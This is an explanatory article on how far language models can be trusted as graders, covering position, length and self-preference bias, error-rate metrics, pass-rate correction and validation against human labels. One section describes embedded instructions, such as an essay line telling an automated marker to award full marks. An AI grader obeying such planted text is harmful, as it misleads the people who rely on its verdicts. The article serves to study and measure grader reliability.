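# How far a language model can be trusted to grade text: self-preference, embedded instructions and validation

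## What a language model does when it grades text

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade a great deal of text as well as write it. Developers use one model to score another's answers, researchers rank new models by the verdicts of older ones, and online services use models to decide which messages a user may see. Researchers call a model in this role an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model), or more plainly a grader. Models are faster and cheaper than human graders, but their errors may be biased, for example towards text that resembles their own or towards a verdict the writer has told them to give.

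### From prompt to verdict

A grader can be a general-purpose model or one that developers have trained further for grading. Either way, someone writes a prompt for it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) expresses grading as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the text to grade, which may be one item, a pair or a longer list. C is the context, which consists of the task instructions, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. P is the model, whose parameters stay fixed while it grades, and R is the result.

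X and C are written as separate arguments, but in a typical prompt they reach the model as one continuous stretch of text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example template. It starts with instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and give a verdict of "A", "B", or "C" for a tie. The user's question and the two answers follow, and only lines in square brackets mark where each answer starts and stops.

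The model processes a grading prompt as it does any other. It computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats. The verdict is part of the text generated this way. Depending on the prompt, it may be a score from 1 to 10, a choice between answers, or a label such as "allowed", with or without a written rationale.

Some interfaces also expose the probabilities themselves. For a yes-or-no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula

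p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO)),

where q is the model's probability at the point where the verdict falls, summed over every token that spells that verdict. A grader that puts 0.45 on yes and 0.30 on no has p(YES) = 0.60. If it prints its likeliest verdict, it prints "yes", exactly as it would at 0.99, and the difference between a lean and a near-certainty disappears. The loss matters in practice. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three small open models and compared the likeliest verdict with the average of all possible verdicts, each weighted by its probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, largely because the likeliest score so often produces ties.

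These probabilities are much less informative when the grader writes out its reasons first. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score single answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, and found that the average spread of its scores fell from 0.103 of the scale to 0.039 when it gave reasons before scoring. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that across 279 verdicts that followed written reasoning, the median probability of the chosen word was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The reasoning had already settled the verdict and the chosen word only repeated it, so a probability near 1 is no evidence that the case was easy.

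### Pairs, scores, rubrics and policies

In pairwise grading, the model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This suits benchmarks and leaderboards, which aim to produce a ranking, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and twenty make 190. Scoring each answer separately avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone changes the grading model.

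Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a model towards answers that earn a higher reward. The reward often comes from a reward model, which *JudgeBench* (2024) describes as scoring each answer independently, without seeing the rival answer. Bias in the grader then affects more than rankings, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader overrates.

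In rubric grading, the grader receives a written list of criteria and decides separately whether the answer meets each one. For medical advice, the criteria might include whether the answer gives the dose and whether it mentions the interaction with alcohol. *FairJudge* (2026) cites Prometheus, an open model built for grading, as an example of a grader that uses an explicit rubric. The format suits paper review because conference forms already ask for separate marks on soundness and originality, and Al Masoud and colleagues list AI-assisted review among the current uses of graders.

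A grader can classify a single text under a written policy, returning a label without comparing the text to another or scoring it on a scale. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists automated content moderation among the established applications of LLM judges. When the label decides whether a service shows a text, blocks it or sends it to a person, the grader acts as a screen. Services for teenagers use such screens. A screen's wrong verdict affects a user directly and is not averaged with thousands of others.

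### MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and the first list of biases

The practice took its present shape in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences match people's. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. For MT-Bench, they collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare them. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with these human judges 85% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 81% of the time.

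That result made the method respectable, but the 85% leaves out ties, and the researchers counted as a tie every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when they swapped the two answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random voting would give 33%. GPT-4 still did about as well as a person on this task, but the task was harder to agree on than "over 80%" suggests. The study was also about helpfulness, and the paper acknowledges that it largely neglects safety, so it provides no evidence for using a model as a screen.

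They named three biases in the same paper. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt. To test for it, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed graders the two near-equivalent answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 24%, although the prompt told all three to ignore the order. This is a hard test because position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes.

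Newer graders do better, but unevenly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026. They showed every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the first position was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model was also the most repeatable grader in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 on repeated runs, so a grader can give consistent verdicts and still favour one position. Many of the models were more sensitive to order on harder material. The median flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places, was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench, whose pairs are labelled for objective correctness.

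When a language model compares two answers, the position it favours can change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the second in 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected its choice. Anyone who relies on a pairwise grader therefore needs to measure its position bias on their own task.

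The usual remedy is to grade each pair twice, once in each order, and record a win only when both verdicts agree. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, when a verdict flips, the grader has picked opposite answers in the two orders, so swapping does not in itself make it less accurate, but calling the pair a tie discards a verdict that may have been right. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that position swapping lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three graders.

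The way software reads the verdict can inflate position bias too. Some evaluation tools compare the probabilities of the two verdict letters at the first token instead of letting the model write its verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three small Qwen3 models were about to write something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. Forcing a letter at that point gave a flip rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the models could finish writing. The forced letter nearly always pointed to whichever answer came first. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions, so the distortion mainly misleads people auditing a grader. The team tested only open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger graders may behave differently.

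Length bias is a preference for longer text whatever its content. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. By 2026 Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict for all 21 models, which suggests the bias had nearly disappeared, though they used a single prompt. *Judging the Judges* tested pairs where one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three graders clearly preferred the longer text, Claude leaned towards the shorter and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. These results are compatible with the low correlations, because a test built around padding can find a preference even when the correlation across ordinary pairs is near zero.

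The third item on the 2023 list was "self-enhancement bias", a grader's liking for its own answers.

### Counting a grader's errors

An evaluator can expose a bias by swapping the order of two answers or padding one, without knowing which answer is better. To measure how often a grader is right, the evaluator needs a gold label for each item, which is the verdict treated as correct. Gold labels can come from human experts, from a test that a computer can run or, less reliably, from a panel of other models. Suppose experts have labelled 200 answers, 120 good and 80 bad, and the grader has passed or failed each one.

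| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers (gold label) | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Bad answers (gold label) | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the grader marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative. With "good" as the positive class, sensitivity is 108/120, or 0.90, and specificity is 56/80, or 0.70. A report needs to state which class it treats as positive. For a screen the positive class is usually "harmful", and a reader who assumes it is "good" will mistake each number for the other.

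Raw agreement is the share of all items on which grader and gold label coincide, (108 + 56)/200 = 0.82. Some of that would happen by luck. The experts call 60% of answers good and the grader passes 66%, so two unrelated markers with those habits would agree on 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.532 of items. Cohen's kappa removes that share:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.62.

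A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A grader that passed everything would agree with these experts 60% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Kappa and raw agreement both depend on the proportion of good and bad answers. If the same grader, with the same error rates, graded 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, agreement would rise to 0.88 while kappa would fall to about 0.47. Sensitivity and specificity measure the grader's accuracy on each class separately, so they apply better to new settings, as long as the new items are of similar difficulty.

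The pass rate is also misleading. The grader passes 66% of the answers when 60% are good, because its 24 wrong passes outnumber its 12 wrong failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through a grader with the same error rates and shows that its raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are good and too low when more than 75% are. A set of human-labelled items makes it possible to correct the pass rate.

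Published agreement figures depend on how agreement is calculated and which benchmark is used. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 0.849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance seems to explain only part of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third, correcting for chance alone would lower 0.849 to about 0.77. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, which their raw figure excludes and their kappa apparently includes. The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 models on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

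### Two faults with a common root

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. It is hard to establish because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right, as Yang and colleagues stress. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues declined to call it a bias.

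An embedded instruction is text inside the graded material that is addressed to the grader and meant to change its verdict. For example, a student might end an essay with a line telling any automated marker to award full marks. Unlike self-preference, an embedded instruction requires someone to intend it. An evaluator can therefore estimate self-preference from a fair sample of ordinary answers, but can learn little about future embedded instructions from such a sample, because their number and ingenuity depend on what writers stand to gain and what they have learned about the grader.

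Self-preference and obedience to embedded instructions both arise because a model grades text with the same machinery it uses to write text and follow instructions. In one case from 2023, GPT-4 had to grade two answers to an arithmetic problem about book prices, whose correct total is $280. When asked to solve the problem separately, it got $280. When grading a wrong answer of $295, however, it wrote out the right subtotals, added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. The wrong figure swayed it without any planted instruction. Text that a model finds familiar may sway it in a similar way, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that self-preference is part of a broader preference for text the model finds unsurprising. A planted command reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the real instructions.

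Overall error rates can hide both self-preference and the effect of embedded instructions. If all 24 wrongly passed answers in the table came from the grader's own model, or if all 24 contained a line addressed to the grader, sensitivity would still be 0.90 and specificity 0.70.

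## Checking a grader against human labels

The sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70 in the table of 200 answers depend on the choice of answers and labellers. A badly drawn sample can shift both figures by ten percentage points, and no later calculation will reveal the error. The order of the steps also matters, because some are less useful once the people involved have seen the grader's verdicts.

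### From the decision to the labels

The evaluator first decides what the grader is for. A developer may want a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are good, a comparison between two systems, or a verdict on each item. Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out in a rate if they are equally common, but each one matters when every item needs a verdict. The evaluator also sets the standard for success at this stage. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested graders on medical advice in Rwanda. They decided in advance that a grader would count as equivalent to clinicians only if its average score on a five-point scale was within 0.2 points of theirs.

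The sample then has to come from the material the grader will be used on, with the same users, languages and systems, and with the dull and malformed items left in. A random draw is the safest way to get it. Bad answers may be scarce in a random draw, though, and taking equal numbers of passes and failures instead distorts the estimates unless they are reweighted. Suppose an evaluator picks 100 answers that the grader passed and 100 that it failed, from a stream just like the one in the table. About 82 of the passes turn out to be good and about 82 of the failures bad, so sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 0.82, when the true figures are 0.90 and 0.70. To recover the true figures, the evaluator has to weight each group by its share of the stream, which here is 66% passes and 34% failures.

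People should label the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. A labeller who sees "pass" next to an answer may look less hard for its faults, and some of the measured agreement will then be deference to the grader. The labellers and the grader also need the same criteria and the same text. A developer who rewrites the grader's prompt until its verdicts match the labels needs a fresh set of labelled examples for the final check, because the prompt has been fitted to the old ones.

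Before comparing the grader with human labellers, the evaluator measures how far the labellers agree with each other. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide for software developers, recommends measuring this with Cohen's kappa for two labellers or Fleiss' kappa for three or more, and sets a target of at least 0.61. If the labellers fall well short of that, the criteria probably need rewriting, and it is too early to blame the grader.

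Checking that a grader agrees with itself can't replace checking it against human labels. When Williams and colleagues ran the same models again on the same answers, kappa averaged 0.90 between runs but 0.22 between models and clinicians.

The last step is to count the errors in each class and calculate a confidence interval for each rate. With 120 good answers, a sensitivity of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.95. With 80 bad answers, a specificity of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.80. The width of each interval depends on the number of answers in that class, so a set of 2,000 answers with only 20 bad ones gives a very imprecise estimate of specificity.

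### Correcting a pass rate

The gap between a grader's pass rate and the true share of good answers changes with that share, so a gap measured on one set shouldn't simply be subtracted from the pass rate on another. On the labelled set, the grader passed 66% of answers when 60% were good, a gap of six points. If the same grader passes 54% of 1,000 new answers, subtracting six points to get 48% gives the wrong estimate.

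The passes come from two groups. Good answers pass at a rate equal to the sensitivity. Bad answers pass at a rate of one minus the specificity. So

raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

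true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a raw rate of 0.54, the formula gives (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. This matches the counts, because out of 1,000 answers, 360 of the 400 good ones and 180 of the 600 bad ones pass, which makes 540 passes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to graders.

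The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts, so all 180 bad answers are still marked as passes. This doesn't matter in a report on average quality, but if the grader is screening out harmful messages, 180 of them will still have got through, however accurate the total is.

For graders with more than two possible verdicts, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table giving the chance of each verdict for each true category. They simulated a conference with six marks, from strong reject to strong accept, and a grader that tended towards the middle marks. The grader gave about 312 papers a weak accept when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. But the table grows quickly with the number of categories. Six categories require 36 entries, and the labelled set needs enough examples of each true category to estimate them.

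The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and is a standard measure of a test's quality. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. The grader in the example has a J of 0.60. A much worse grader, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, has a J of 0.10. Its raw pass rate is 50% when every answer is bad and 60% when every answer is good. Those ten points cover every true rate from 0% to 100%, so a two-point chance error in the raw rate becomes a 20-point error after correction. When J is 0, the raw rate carries no information about quality, and the formula divides by zero.

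The formula can also produce impossible pass rates. If the original grader passed only 28% of a batch, the corrected rate would be about −3%. Software can replace a negative rate with zero, but the evaluator should treat it as a sign that the sample is small or that the error rates no longer apply.

### How wide the interval should be

A corrected rate inherits uncertainty from two places. The raw rate comes from a finite number of graded answers, and the error rates come from a finite number of labelled ones. Lee and colleagues combine them in an approximate variance. With θ for the true rate, p for the raw rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, it is

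[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of graded answers, m₀ the number of labelled bad answers and m₁ the number of labelled good ones. The first term shrinks as the grader marks more answers. The other two shrink only when people label more.

In the running example, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 40%, with an interval of about 28% to 52%. An evaluator who treated the error rates as exact would report 35% to 45%. One who skipped the correction would report 51% to 57%, which is narrower still but excludes the true rate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the labelled set, and most of that from the specificity, so grading a million answers would only narrow the interval to between 29% and 51%. In simulations with similar sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that the interval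 around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Their published version of the corrected interval also adds a few artificial counts to each sample, which matters mainly when samples are small.

They give an example in which about 200 labelled items are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. The example is unusually favourable because it assumes a raw rate of 30% from a grader with a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is then zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a rate can't be negative. At a raw rate of 54%, the same formula requires about 770 labels, even with unlimited graded answers.

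An evaluator can save some labels by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, about ten good and ten bad answers, and then labelling more of the class that adds more uncertainty. For a raw rate of 54% and 200 labels, their rule gives about 119 bad answers and 81 good ones. With unlimited graded answers, the margin is then 9.3 points, compared with 10.7 under the table's split of 80 and 120.

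The grader may not be worth the trouble if people are going to label 200 answers anyway, since they could simply report the share they found to be good. The following margins of error assume 200 labeled answers drawn at random from a stream in which 40% are good, plus unlimited verdicts from the grader.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 54% | close to 0 |
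| Correction formula | 40% | ± 9.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 40% | ± 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 40% | ± 5.5 points |

For this grader, human labels alone do better than the correction formula. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can do better, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. They tested seven recent graders against human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

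PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, uses the same labels differently. It starts from the share of labelled answers that people judged good, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rate on the whole stream and its pass rate on the labelled answers. If the labelled sample has a higher pass rate than the stream, it probably also has a higher share of good answers, so the method lowers the estimate a little. When the grader is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. Those labels have to come from the stream under study. If the stream changes from 60% good answers to 40%, old labels will bias the estimate, whereas the correction formula still works as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

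### Why error rates do not carry over

That last condition makes the correction formula attractive in practice. Labels are expensive and new systems arrive constantly, so a team would like to measure a grader once and reuse the figures. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that both sets use the same grader and prompt, but they acknowledge that it may fail if length or style affects the grader differently in each set.

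Suppose a grader gives two systems the same raw pass rate of 66%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 on each. On the first system its specificity is 0.70, so the true pass rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 60%. The second system is the grader's own model, whose mistakes it overlooks more easily, so its specificity there is only 0.50 and the true rate is (0.66 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 40%, 20 points lower. If the second system's raw rate rose to 69%, correcting it with the first system's error rates would give 65%, above the first system's 60%, although the second system's true rate would be only 47.5%.

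Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this failure in general. When an evaluator corrects system A with error rates measured on system B, the error in A's estimate approaches

[ θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity) ] / J,

where θ is A's true rate, each difference is A's value minus B's, and J is the value measured on B. In the example this gives (0.60 × 0.20) / 0.60, which is the missing 20 points. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch, so a weak grader makes borrowed error rates more dangerous. In one set of simulations J was 0.3 on the first system and rose to 0.6 on the second. The shared correction then did worse than no correction at all.

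Fiedler also tested the methods on real answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions grouped by subject. The answers came from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The graders were given each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the gold labels. The results on biology, with Mistral Large as the grader, were as follows.

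| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen and made that result look certain. The grader had recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 on one model and 0.09 on the other. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

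Self-preference does not explain this case, because the second grader, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as Gemma 3 and was also much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. The gold labels may be part of the problem. The prompt was about the quality of the reasoning, but the answer key records only the final letter, so a grader that rejected bad reasoning that happened to reach the right letter would be marked wrong.

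Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J for each system and the difference in J between systems, each with an interval. A difference in J clearly away from zero rules out shared error rates, but one compatible with zero doesn't make it safe to assume them. On mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting both models' scores with shared error rates still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points. A plausible comparison also doesn't prove that the grader is sound. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. The estimated difference between the two models was almost exactly right because both scores were about 39 points too high.

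To check whether a grader's error rates on one system also apply to another, an evaluator needs human labels for both, which is much of the work that reusing the rates was meant to save. Replacing the grader takes less new labelling, because the new one can mark answers that people have already labelled. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a compromise for graders that approve too many answers. A regression calibrated on human labels for five systems, which took about 200 hours of work, reduced the largest error to 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote among graders. The correction still assumes that any new system resembles those five.

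Fiedler's reporting rules follow from these failures. A report should state what quantity it estimates and whether the figure is raw or corrected, and should separate claims about one system from comparisons between systems. It should give the size of the labelled set and say whether systems share it. It should also say which sources of random variation the intervals cover, and give sensitivity, specificity and J, plus the difference in J for any comparison. When the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler asks evaluators to weaken the claim and not to choose a method because it gives the number they want.

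### Clinicians and graders in Rwanda

Checking a grader is harder for medical advice than for an exam, because medical advice seldom comes with an answer key. In the study by Williams and colleagues, for example, community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions of the kind they might send to a clinical support service, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. The researchers randomly selected 524 question-answer pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Six doctors from Butaro District Hospital rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of local context.

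Five models graded the same material, each with the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians on 4 of the 11 criteria, Google's medical model MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on none. Gemini graded far too generously and GPT-5 far too harshly. A weighted combination of three models matched the clinicians on 5 criteria.

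"Matching" here refers to average scores. A grader could match the clinicians' average while disagreeing with them about individual answers, and the average kappa of 0.22 between graders and clinicians suggests that this happened often. Agreement among the clinicians was also low, with an average kappa of 0.32, about half the level that Chrome for Developers recommends. Kappa tends to be low when most scores cluster at one end of a scale, so this comparison is rough, but it indicates that the clinicians' scores were an unsettled standard.

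The graders did worst on the criterion for demographic bias, which covers bias by age, sex, ethnicity or income. Virtually all of them gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some of the same answers. A grader that always gives the top mark has a sensitivity of zero for biased answers and a specificity of one, so J is zero and its scores contain no information that a correction could recover. Combining graders did not help because they all missed the same problems. An overall average across the 11 criteria would have hidden this failure.

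The size of the graders' errors also changed with language. On Kinyarwanda material, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' than on English material, and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, while GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. Checking these graders only in English would have given the wrong error figures for much of their intended use.

These results are for 2025 models with a single plain prompt, and newer models or prompts with detailed local guidelines might do better. The task matters at least as much as the model and prompt. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.852 for a grader that sorted exchanges between surgical patients and an AI system into four categories. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, a grader using yes-or-no criteria that doctors had written for each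 case also performed on a par with physicians. Judging whether an answer states the correct dose is easier, for people and models alike, than judging how well it shows an understanding of rural Rwanda.

The clinicians were considerably more likely to give high ratings to answers by fellow clinicians than to answers by models. The human answers may have been better, but the data can't rule out that the clinicians preferred a familiar style. If they did, a grader that matched their labels perfectly would reproduce that preference.

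### When experts disagree

The correction formula assumes that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that they resolve disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. If some labels are wrong, the grader's measured error rates will be too. Suppose 60% of answers are good and the labellers get one in ten wrong at random. A perfect grader would then appear to have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.86. But if people and the grader make the same mistakes, for instance because both overrate answers written in a confident tone, the grader looks better than it is.

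Some disagreement comes from vague criteria or oversight, and a second look can remove it. In the Rwandan study, two doctors scored each answer independently, then discussed every criterion on which they differed by more than one point, with a third doctor leading. They could not settle 18 of the 524 pairs, and the researchers dropped these, so *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the study that collected the ratings, counts 506.

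Dropping disputed cases hardly matters if they make up 3% of a sample, but it does if they make up 20%. If a grader is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of disputed ones, its overall accuracy is 88%, but an evaluator who drops the disputed 20% will report 95%. Those cases will still come up when the grader is used. Keeping the scores from before any discussion is also useful. Williams and colleagues did not record how the discussions changed the scores, so nobody can tell how much of the final agreement came from persuasion.

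Other disagreements are real differences of opinion, as when people judge whether a joke is offensive. A majority vote gives a 7–5 split the same label as a 12–0 one, whereas keeping the whole distribution of opinion preserves the difference. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, calibrated on five sets of human ratings. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided to suit the purpose, with many items and a few raters each for checking a grader against the majority view, or fewer items and more raters each for studying the range of opinion.

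With the whole distribution of human labels, an evaluator can compare the grader with individual people. But a grader can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, without judging any better, just by always siding with the majority. Suppose seven of twelve raters call an item harmful. Two raters picked at random agree with each other 47% of the time, while a grader that answers "harmful" agrees with a random rater 58% of the time. This effect may partly explain GPT-4's slight lead over human judges on MT-Bench in 2023.

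If the goal is to estimate a rate, the evaluator can record this item as 7/12 harmful instead of forcing it to yes or no, and prediction-powered inference accepts such labels. But a screen must either show the item or hold it back, so someone has to decide how many objections are enough. A threshold of three objections out of twelve counts more items as harmful than a majority rule does, so the same grader will have a different sensitivity. The team should therefore choose the threshold before seeing which one makes the grader look best, and report it with the error rates.

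Experts can be wrong even when they all agree. Williams and colleagues note that a model may disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer, but they could not test this without an independent definition of correctness. Clinical guidelines help where they exist, but they leave many cases open. In those cases the figures measure agreement with a particular group of doctors, so an honest report describes the group and does not call the result accuracy.

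## Measuring whether a grader favours its own text

The simplest test of self-preference is to show a grader pairs of unsigned answers, one its own and one by another model, and count how often it picks its own. This count can overstate bias because the grader's own answers may be better. Suppose it picks its own answer on 750 of 1,000 questions, and a check of all 1,000 finds that its own answer was better on 700. Most of the 750 choices may then be correct.

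Counting how often a grader picks its own text can even rank graders in the wrong order. A model that always writes the better answer should pick itself every time, which gives it the highest possible self-preference score, 100%. A weak model that deserves to win on 10% of questions but picks itself on 50% scores much lower, even though it wrongly picks itself on at least 40% of questions.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The 11 models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Using the same rivals matters because a grader that meets only weak opponents will pick itself more often. More accurate models picked their own answers more often, with correlations of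 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 on factual questions and 0.77 in programming. But they were also better graders, with correlations of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 on the same tasks, so their higher rates of self-choice might largely reflect good judgement.

### Questions with a checkable answer

To separate bias from good judgement, Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks whose answers a computer can check. It compares the final number on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the chosen letter on MMLU (multiple-choice questions of fact) with the correct answer, and it runs the code on MBPP+ (short programming exercises). They then kept only the questions where one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, so a grader that picked its own answer was objectively either correct or mistaken.

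One of their measures is the share of self-choices that were correct. On MATH500 it was 96.6% for the largest Qwen model and 95.2% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and on the other two tasks it was between 81% and 89%. The team concludes that strong models favour themselves mostly legitimately. But a strong model can score high on this measure without grading well. A model that has the right answer to 95% of the contested questions and blindly picks itself every time will score 95%. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that the model writes good answers, and much weaker evidence that it grades well.

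Their other, stricter measure is how often the grader still picks its own answer on the contested questions it got wrong. This is one minus the specificity, with "own answer is better" as the positive class. A grader that always picks its own answer would score 100%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, although it picked its own answer on only 55% and 52% of all questions in those two sets. More accurate models gave fewer wrong answers, but they tended to pick a larger share of them on both sets. The trend on programming was in the same direction but weaker.

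Two things other than favouritism could contribute to the 86%. Questions that a strong model gets wrong are probably hard, and a grader that can't solve a problem may be unable to identify the correct solution. Guessing alone would give about 50%. The grader may also repeat the mistake that produced its wrong answer. If it calculates that the answer to a problem is 12, it will prefer a solution that ends in 12, whoever wrote it. To test whether authorship matters, the evaluator needs to see how the grader treats the same kind of mistake in another model's answer.

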